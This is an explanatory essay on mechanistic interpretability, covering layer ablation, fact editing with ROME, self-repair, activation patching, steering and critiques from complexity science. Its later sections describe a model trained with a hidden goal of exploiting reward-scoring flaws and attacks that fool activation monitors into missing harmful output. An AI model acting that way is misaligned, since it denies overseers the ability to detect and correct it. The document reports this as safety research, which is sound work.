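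However, the ratio doesn't show how crowded the stream is. Many neurons may be inactive on a given token, and several may contribute to the same signal. In telecommunications, bandwidth and noise together determine how much information a channel can carry per second, but the 48 to 1 ratio gives no comparable limit for GPT-2.

### Signals between heads

Some attention heads use the residual stream much like a communication channel. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied the name circuit in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the wrong name. They split each S-inhibition head's write matrix into 64 components, each writing in a single direction. In one head, the component that best matched what a name mover reads had a match score five standard deviations above the average.

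The researchers then replaced a head's whole output with a point on one of these lines. Moving the point one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the point the other way made the name mover avoid the second, whatever the names were. This signal has a sender, a receiver and a simple code, so "channel" describes it well.

Merullo and colleagues also found something like a bandwidth limit. GPT-2 uses three dimensions to track positions in a list, and its recall gets worse when many items share that space. Interventions based on this mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20%.

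However, they did not find such a narrow channel between the two heads of the induction circuit. They also knew from earlier research which heads to examine. When they compared whole heads rather than their components, heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* instead scores every pair of parts against chance, without choosing a behaviour first. For every induction head in GPT-2 small, the strongest match is the expected previous token head. Half of the links it selects between heads span five or more layers. Heads in the first layer tend to write outside the directions that heads in the next seven layers read, but they align strongly with heads in the last two layers and with the final output matrix. In a pipeline, the first stage would mainly supply the second. The map uses only weights, so it shows which signals could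 pass between parts, not which ones do on real text.

### Messages without addresses

Unlike a telephone call, a signal in the residual stream has no intended receiver. Every later part picks up whatever overlaps with the directions it reads. In the two-dimensional example, the neuron that reads along (0, 1) receives 4 whether or not this helps the network. Training can strengthen a useful overlap by changing the weights that write the signal or the weights that read it, and the same signal may affect dozens of other parts. Radio is a closer comparison, although radio stations still broadcast to an intended audience.

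An experiment in the same paper shows that directions in the stream that are important for copying can be needed for much else too. Removing two directions destroyed between 82% and 96% of the ability to copy repeated random tokens in six models. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by between 1.3 and 9.7, which means that the typical probability of the right next token fell by a factor of about 4 in the mildest case and 16,000 in the worst. Removing two random directions did almost no damage.

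### Removing and swapping layers

The equations for a layer suggest why a model might survive losing one. Suppose two layers compute *f* and *g*. In a network where each layer replaces its input, the result is *g*(*f*(*h*)), and without *f* the second layer receives a kind of input it never met in training. In a transformer, the result is

*h* + *f*(*h*) + *g*(*h* + *f*(*h*))

and without *f* it is *h* + *g*(*h*). The second layer still receives most of what it normally would, provided that *f*(*h*) is small compared with *h*.

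*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier research on image classifiers, which found that networks with residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running vector, kept working when layers were removed, while convolutional networks without those connections did not. When the paper repeated the test on transformers, only the first layer was crucial.

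Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Removing or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

These percentages are for one token at a time. If each prediction has an independent 5% chance of changing, a 20-token continuation has about a 36% chance of staying the same. If the chance of changing is 28%, the chance that the continuation stays the same is close to zero. A model with a layer removed may still write fluent text, but the text will usually differ from the full model's. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the missing layer, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the layer normally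 does little.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one. In a made-up example, suppose the stream is a single number, 10. Layer A adds 10% of its input, and layer B adds 1. The result is 12 in the original order and 12.1 in the opposite order. Removing A gives 11, a much bigger change. But order matters when one layer depends on what another has added. If B adds 1 only when its input is above 10.5, the original order still gives 12, but swapping the layers gives 11 because B receives 10 and adds nothing.

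*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tests larger changes. It compares layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom can add a few strokes to the canvas or pass it on unchanged. The table shows the effects of changing a block of middle layers in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Skip them | Gradual decline as the block grows |
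| Run them in reverse order | Gradual decline, milder than skipping |
| Run them in random order | Milder than reversing |
| Run them all on the same input and average the results | Milder than skipping, worse than reversing |
| The same, with the average fed back in, for three rounds | The least damage |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | A rapid fall to the level of guessing |

A car factory that ran its stations in random order wouldn't produce working cars. The painters are a better metaphor for layers, since their strokes mostly still help when made in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that the middle layers do different jobs. This is plausible, but repeating one layer many times may also push the residual stream far outside the range that later layers can handle.

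Many of these changes reduced performance most on mathematical word problems, and less on tests of common sense. Sun and colleagues suggest that some tasks need steps in a particular order even within a single pass through the network. The pipeline metaphor may be partly right for those tasks.

### Four stages with fuzzy boundaries

Lad and colleagues also propose four "stages of inference", based on which kinds of computation are most common at each depth:

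1. *Detokenization*: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Their heads pay more attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do.
2. *Feature engineering*: up to about the middle, the model builds up information about the text. Probes for properties such as place and time become more accurate, but there is little progress towards predicting the next token.
3. *Prediction ensembling*: in the second half, many neurons raise the probabilities of particular tokens. Because they work as a group, losing one layer does limited harm.
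4. *Residual sharpening*: near the end, neurons that lower the probabilities of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

These are stages in a weak sense. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are fuzzy, several stages can occur at once, and particular kinds of token may go through them differently. An engineer would expect a device with four stages to have clear boundaries between them.

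The order of the layers is clearest at the two ends of the network. Sun and colleagues compared activations across layers in Llama 2 13B and found that the middle layers closely resembled one another, while the first few and the last one or two differed from them. These experiments all used models from 2023 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

### A workspace in the middle layers

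In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's direction to the activations makes the model more likely, on average over 1,000 prompts, to produce that token now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions.

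About 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model says. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changed its answer to "Rugby". A broader test split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

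The J-space carries meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. The researchers call the layers before this range "sensory" and the layers after it "motor". They tested the first boundary without the lens by giving the model a blend of two countries' names as input. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% onwards they were close to those for one country or the other. This is better evidence for a real transition than the lens readings alone, though the researchers note that the transition is more gradual in some models and that examining only 25 layers makes it look sharper.

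Some calculations also happen in a visible order across the layers. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. A sequence like this would explain why reordering layers hurts performance on math so much.

The study also supports the picture of a broadcast. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the wrong language, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and "Franc" as the old currency. One representation therefore feeds several computations. But when the model continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so not every computation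 uses that representation.

Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP layers amplify J-space directions up to ten times as much as random ones. Some of this is expected, because the lens selects directions that affect later outputs. In a stronger test, the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in these layers that best relay J-space content between tokens. The model's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Its next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

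### What "global workspace" adds

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work largely in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and reaches all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many similarities to the J-space. But like "channel", the name implies more than the experiments show.

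It implies separate processors, for example. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of clearly encapsulated modules. In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin and three co-authors argue that without such modules it is unclear what "global broadcast" means, since the theory defines it as reaching every module.

The theory also assumes feedback. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace and return them to the processors they came from. A transformer's later layers can't send anything back to its earlier layers at the same token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers, or the text the model has already written, might partly replace these loops.

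A workspace should also have a small capacity, but whether this one does depends on what is counted. The figure of 25 counts directions, and several directions can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them across all the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer. When the list was all animals, the lens showed nearly all of them once the model had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The model was probably representing the category, which a count of separate items would miss.

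## Can a behaviour be located in one part, repaired there, or turned up like a dial?

A mechanic finds the faulty part of a car, repairs or replaces it, and adjusts the settings until the car runs well. Someone who thinks of a language model as a machine may hope to correct its false beliefs or bad habits in the same way.

Researchers can often change what a model says by changing a single part of it. But the same change may work equally well in other parts, so its success doesn't show where the behaviour was located. Removing a part doesn't reliably show this either, because other parts often compensate. Researchers can also turn some behaviours up or down on some prompts, usually with side effects.

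### Where is the Space Needle?

Given the text "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT models reliably predict "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls such a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. Run the text normally and record every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
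3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded activations, and measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the text.

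They tested this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing the second matrix *W* of one MLP. This matrix turns a vector of neuron activations, the key *k*, into an output, the value *Wk*. ROME takes the key *k*\* that "Space Needle" produces and searches for a value *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes *W* so that the old key produces the new value. In a simplified form, with a key of length 1, the new matrix is

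*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*k*\*ᵀ

Multiplying the edited weight matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For a key at right angles to *k*\*, the added term is zero, so the output stays the same. A key whose dot product with *k*\* is 0.3 gets 30% of the change, which is how an edit can also change other facts. The full method uses keys from a sample of Wikipedia text to keep this interference small.

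On a standard set of factual questions, the editing method ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary further training of a single layer reached 99.6%, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the edit was made where the fact was stored.

### Editing in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best in the layer where tracing locates a fact, as they should if the model stores the fact there. For each of 652 facts that the open model GPT-J gets right, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit to that layer. The correlation was close to zero in most layers, and it was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default.

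The layer that ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance in the edits' success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variance is probably the gap between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

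Tracing and editing can both work, even at different layers, because tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the network and editing shows where a change can override it. For example, suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 9 together add 10 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit to layer 17 adds 20 to the logit of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layers 5 to 9 still add 10 to the logit of "Seattle".

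Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to. They thought this would be surprising, because earlier research suggested that swapping layers greatly damages a transformer. The later experiments described in the previous section make it less surprising, since the models tolerated swaps among their middle layers fairly well. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. If they were right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold the new fact, but not that it held the old one.

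Tracing has still been useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. But someone who only wants to edit a model can skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits language models' moral judgements, ran ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit and did no tracing.

### When other parts compensate

Removing a part might show what it normally does, even if changing it doesn't. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of an attention layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The layer's *direct effect* is what its output contributes to the logit of the predicted token while everything else stays fixed. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

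For most prompts and most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may also rely on what is missing. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was ablated.

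Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of "Anna". When a researcher ablates it, a later backup head and a later MLP change their outputs, and both changes hide the ablated head's role.

| Part | Contribution before | Contribution after ablating the head |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| MLP that lowers the logit | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
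| Logit of "Anna" | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The logit falls by only 0.6, although the head contributed 2, so someone who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's contribution by 70%. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored roughly the same share of what was lost at the middle depths where the effect was strongest.

The head's "true" importance is hard to state here, because it supplies 2 in the intact network, yet the network would manage almost as well without it. A mechanic rarely has this problem, because a car's spare tyre doesn't take over until someone fits it.

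Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation when they removed single heads in several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. The compensation was only partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

Another cause they found is rescaling, which involves no backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so whatever remains is scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Without the head it should be 9.5, but if the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%, it is 9.69. The measured loss is then 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed its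 output. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that the rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers.

The engineering metaphor "self-repair" suggests that the network notices damage and fixes it. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed the models were repairing themselves intentionally. After discovering the effect of rescaling, they warned that much of the apparent repair may be a by-product of pushing the network into states that no text would produce.

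When researchers ablate the name mover heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, the negative name mover heads can also offset part of the effect. Once the name movers no longer raise a name's logit, the negative heads lower it less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two of these negative heads account for 39% of this self-repair.

Compensation does limited harm to circuit research, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and researchers will still identify them as important even if ablation understates their effects. Parts near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified, since compensation can push their measured effects to either side of it. Rushing and Nanda add that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have backups, though they call this evidence anecdotal. This apparent lack of backups may help explain why the induction circuit did comparatively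 well in the tests of boundaries.

### A patch that opens a new path

Activation patching has a problem of the opposite kind, because it can make an unimportant part look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, stores it in three hidden units as (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

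output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

so the output always equals *x*. The third unit does all the work. The first has no influence on the output, and the second would have, but it is always 0.

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole part to find out which direction carries a feature. Patching the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input. But *h*₃, the unit that normally carries the input, still holds 1. The patch took the difference between the two runs from *h*₁, which has no influence on the output, and wrote part of it into *h*₂, which is normally inactive.

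Makelov and colleagues report the same thing in GPT-2 small. In the name task, patching the whole MLP in layer 8 slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. But patching one direction inside that MLP, found by optimisation, cut the preference by 46.7%. It is odd for patching part of a component to have a larger effect than patching all of it. When they removed the portion of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, going from 140.7% to 127.5%, so the method can also find directions that the model uses.

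This result also helps explain why ROME works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, so an edit could also succeed by opening a path the model doesn't normally use. They cite other studies in which a successful edit often failed to change facts that follow from the edited one. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a model might still give dollars as the currency visitors need there. By contrast, replacing a faulty part in a car normally fixes everything that depends on it.

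In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to *h*₃, the unit that everyone agrees is genuine in the small network. Patching *h*₃ from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives 5, but only 1.8 after they remove the portion that can't affect the output, so the genuine direction fails the test.

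The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, and Wu and colleagues patched with it at that length. Restoring it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, brings the output back to 5, so *h*₃ passes, but the supposedly illusory direction then gives 5 as well. Either way, the test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions.

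The evidence from GPT-2 therefore matters more. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that nearly halving the preference, a 46.7% reduction, is still substantial when several parts normally share the work. They disagree about how large an effect has to be before it needs explaining. Even if the 46.7% counts, it shows how the model behaves when that direction is changed, not that the model uses the direction to keep track of names.

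### Turning up one direction

Steering only adds a direction to the activations, so it can be done without knowing where a behaviour comes from. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic released to the public for a day in May 2024. Its researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. They fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model claimed to be the bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the public version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

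The bridge experiment showed that a learned feature can have a strong and recognisable effect on behaviour. The feature was less like a dial, which an engineer can set to a chosen value without disturbing anything else. The change in behaviour went well beyond a slightly greater interest in bridges.

Such high settings may be necessary because the next layer partly undoes the change. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2 in the affected layers. A cosine of −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, and random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost never reach even −0.1. When the researchers scaled up one layer's contribution, the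 next layer opposed it more strongly. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and it developed during training in the models whose history the researchers could check.

The correction is selective. Among the directions that were strongest in one layer's output, the next layer tended either to cancel a change completely or to increase it by about half. If a researcher adds 4 units along one of these directions, the change one layer later could be 0 or 6 units, depending on the direction. The same dial setting can therefore have very different effects on different features.

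Patrawala and colleagues also found that the correction begins to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than doubled. If the same applies to steering, turning up the dial would have little effect at first and then suddenly a large one. They did not test this, but they offer their result as a possible explanation for the extreme settings and suggest steering along directions that the next layer does not correct.

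Steering also works better on some prompts than on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which a steering direction had a strong effect on some prompts, no effect on others, and the opposite of the intended effect on still others. Slightly rewording the prompts often made steering less effective. An average can hide the reversals. If a direction shifts seven prompts by +3 and three prompts by −1, the average shift is +1.8.

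The same review describes side effects of steering. In one study, moderate steering lowered scores by only a couple of percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Stronger steering made the model's writing noticeably worse. MMLU is a lenient test of side effects, because a model can pass it without writing a coherent paragraph.

*AxBench* (2025) compared steering with simpler ways to get the same result. Each test pairs an ordinary instruction with a concept that the answer should include. A language model then gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading well. A 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0, so a model that talks about the concept but ignores the instruction gets no credit. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, while steering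 with sparse autoencoders did much worse.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly because of how the benchmark chose and labelled the features. When they used labelled examples for both steps, steering came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The improvement suggests that some earlier failures came from steering with the wrong features. But researchers must already know which concept they are looking for to label examples of it, and LoRA was not the best method on the benchmark.

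Prompting also cannot always replace steering, because a prompt works only if the model follows it, and the people most interested in steering want a way to control models that might not.

### A scan and a switch

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared the field's goal to a highly accurate MRI for AI. He hoped developers would eventually give each new model something like a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive.

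MRI scans are useful partly because doctors have compared thousands of them with what surgeons and pathologists later found. They know what a tumour looks like and roughly how often a scan misses one. Interpretability researchers have no such collection of confirmed cases. They can train models to deceive and check whether a method detects it, but deception that arises by itself may look different inside the network. Without a known rate of misses, a scan that finds no deception is only weak evidence that there is none.

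The hope of switching deception off goes further than the hope of detecting it. It rests on an inference like this:

1. A direction φ is active when the model deceives someone in tests.
2. Reducing φ makes the model more honest in those tests.
3. Therefore, switching φ off removes deception.

The conclusion follows only if all of the model's deception depends on φ. Researchers apply the same completeness requirement to circuits, but it is much harder to meet for deception. Suppose the tests produce 100 deceptive answers, and switching φ off prevents 90 of them. Researchers can study the remaining ten, but not a kind of deception that no test produced, and the 90% figure doesn't apply to that kind. For example, a direction found in outright lies may play no part when the model misleads someone by leaving out a fact.

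Compensation is another reason for doubt, because the experiments on self-repair show that a behaviour can survive the loss of a part that normally contributes to it. They measured single predictions, so they don't show that a model would find a new way to deceive. But researchers would need to test the model again after flipping the switch, on situations that weren't used to find φ.

The first step of the inference can also fail. Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which produced the bridge feature, also reported features related to deception, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A feature that represents the idea of deception would be active when the model reads a crime novel or helps someone recognise a fraudulent email. Switching it off might make the model worse at spotting liars without making it more honest.

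Defenders of interpretability can accept all of this. Nanda, for example, argued in the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that imperfect tools are still worth having as one safeguard among several. Suppose behavioural tests catch half of all dangerous models and an interpretability method catches 60%. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of dangerous models get past both. If the same models tend to evade both, the figure is higher, up to 40%.

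An audit can also find problems without a complete list of what a model might do, and once someone has found a problem, others can check it by different means. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), one group of researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the scoring system that developers use to train such models. Four other teams, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, analysis of the training data and conversations with the model. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

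The successful teams needed features only as hints about where to look, so the features didn't have to be the network's true parts. But the exercise doesn't show how much the features contributed, since the same teams could also search the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find. An auditor of a new model doesn't know that, and can't decide when to stop looking from a list of suspicious features.

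## Do biology and complexity science offer better descriptions?

In large language models, circuits have blurred boundaries, some parts compensate when others are missing, and the same edit can work in many layers. Some critics conclude that engineering is the wrong field to borrow terms from, and would rather describe a network the way biologists describe an organism or meteorologists describe the weather.

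Biological words have one clear advantage over engineering words: they don't suggest that somebody designed the parts. But they mislead in other ways. The argument from complexity is a good reason to doubt that anyone will explain a whole language model in detail, but a much weaker reason to stop trying to explain its parts.

### The complex-systems argument

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against part-by-part explanation in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They say "mechanistic" evokes clockwork, which people can take apart and understand step by step, whereas a neural network is a complex system with a huge number of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems have emergent properties, which fewer of the same components would not show. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules,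 and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare models with people, who often can't explain their own decisions. A driver choosing between two similar parking spaces, for example, may not know why they picked one over the other. This comparison is less convincing, because interpretability researchers don't depend on a model's account of itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it adds numbers, but researchers could still trace the features involved.

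Some researchers recommend representation engineering, which works from the top down, starting with representations, or patterns of activity across many neurons. To study honesty, for example, researchers can give a model pairs of prompts that ask for truthful and untruthful answers, record the activations, and compute a direction that separates the two groups. They can then measure how active that direction is or use it to steer the model.

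### Weather, flocks and blood cells

A system can be unpredictable even when people understand it completely. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

*x*(next) = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.54, then 0.99. A small difference between two starting values doubles at each step on average. So even though the rule is fully known, an error of one millionth in the starting value typically makes the prediction useless after about 20 steps.

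The weather example also supports the critics less than it seems to. Meteorologists ignore single molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. They can ignore the molecules because those in each box are nearly interchangeable, so averages such as temperature contain most of the information a forecast needs. A network's weights are not interchangeable, since shuffling them would ruin the model while leaving their average unchanged. The analogy therefore gives researchers a reason to look for parts larger than single weights, but it doesn't show that they can do without parts.

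He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use bird flocks as an example of emergence. They argue that nobody could discover a rule such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" by studying an individual bird. But each bird in the flock follows this rule, so an observer who would miss it in a caged bird could find it by watching one bird among others. The example shows that researchers have to study parts in context.

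Molecular biologists have explained many parts of systems that nobody designed. People with sickle-cell anaemia, for example, inherit from both parents a one-letter change in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. After releasing their oxygen, the altered molecules stick together in stiff fibres that bend red blood cells into a sickle shape. The bent cells block small blood vessels.

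Doctors can't predict from this mutation alone how ill a patient will be, because other genes matter too, including those that affect how much foetal haemoglobin the patient still makes. But the account of the altered molecule is correct, and research on foetal haemoglobin led to a therapy that edits patients' blood stem cells so that they make foetal haemoglobin again. British and American regulators approved the therapy in 2023.

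Height is a less encouraging example. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 common genetic variants to it, nearly all with tiny effects, so describing two or three of them couldn't explain why one person is tall. Some network behaviours may resemble sickle-cell anaemia and others height. In GPT-2 small, 26 of the 144 attention heads account for most of the preference for the right name, while arithmetic in larger models seems to depend on many neurons that each contribute a little. Researchers have to find out which kind of behaviour they are studying, because they can't infer it from the complexity of the whole network.

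Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that the organisation between components matters more than the components. Yeast is similarly robust. It has about 6,000 genes and usually survives the loss of any single one, so biologists delete genes in pairs. If yeast survives losing either gene alone but dies when it loses both, the two genes probably do related jobs. The team that studied the name circuit did something similar when it removed other heads before testing whether each head was necessary.

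### A paragraph for a terabyte

Size is a more serious obstacle. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. According to the essay in AI Frontiers, it is unlikely that anyone could compress the model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, a reduction by a factor of more than a billion. The essay argues that if this were possible, a far simpler and more efficient model could probably do the same job.

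This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but people usually want to explain one behaviour at a time. Kästner and Crook reply in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 involve more than 50,000 parameters across five layers, yet a few sentences can describe what they do. The network combines simple edge detectors into detectors for short lines, then for longer lines and rough curves, and finally for curves.

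Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, and every 50,000 of them need three 20-word sentences to explain them. The full explanation would have 600 million words and fill about 6,000 books. Nobody could remember it all, but people could look things up in it, as doctors do in the medical literature. This estimate is very optimistic because the curve detectors are largely rotated copies of one another, and researchers have nothing comparable for most of a language model.

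In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) agree that explaining something involves compressing it. They argue that a network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities, so a shorter description of what it learned must exist. People may still be unable to understand that description, just as a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to read. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the assumption that people can understand what networks learn. They consider it necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but present it as a conjecture.

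Short explanations also tend to leave out unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider this dangerous, because much of a model's complexity may exist to handle such cases, and failures often occur in them. Kästner and Crook give a counterexample from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People could fool it by sticking a label that said "phone" on an apple. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, but researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains why the label works.

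Representation engineering can also miss unusual cases. A single direction for honesty is a very short summary of how a model behaves in many situations, and the unreliable results of steering on some prompts suggest that this summary can leave some of them out.

### Fifteen years of disappointments?

AI Frontiers also judges the field by its results, and calls its returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Some of the evidence fits other researchers' findings. In 2021, for example, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but sentences from a different dataset showed a different pattern. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months identifying parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla involved in one task, but those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

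The list also includes saliency maps, which barely changed when researchers set layers of an image classifier to random values. This is a serious failure, but research on circuits was meant as an alternative to saliency maps. The essay was published in May 2025, before the later evidence about neurons appeared. Its overall verdict was too harsh even then, since researchers had already worked out complete algorithms in small networks. It is more reasonable as a judgement about practical benefits in large models, where simple probes had just done better than sparse autoencoders.

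Another objection is that a network can produce the same behaviour in many different ways internally. Bailey and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by attacking monitors that check a model's activations for signs of harmful output. They optimised inputs so that the model still produced harmful text but its activations looked harmless, and the monitors missed nearly all of it. In one experiment, the defenders retrained their monitor after each attack, and the attacker could still fool it more than 70 times.

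Critics of what they call the "causal-mechanistic paradigm" take results like these to show that knowing a network's internal structure may not be enough to predict or control it. The attacks are good evidence that knowing one mechanism doesn't reveal all the others, but they don't show that the explanation of that mechanism was wrong. Eyes evolved independently in many groups of animals, and biologists can explain an octopus's eye without explaining a fly's. The attacks also don't favour a top-down approach, because they defeated linear probes as well as sparse autoencoders.

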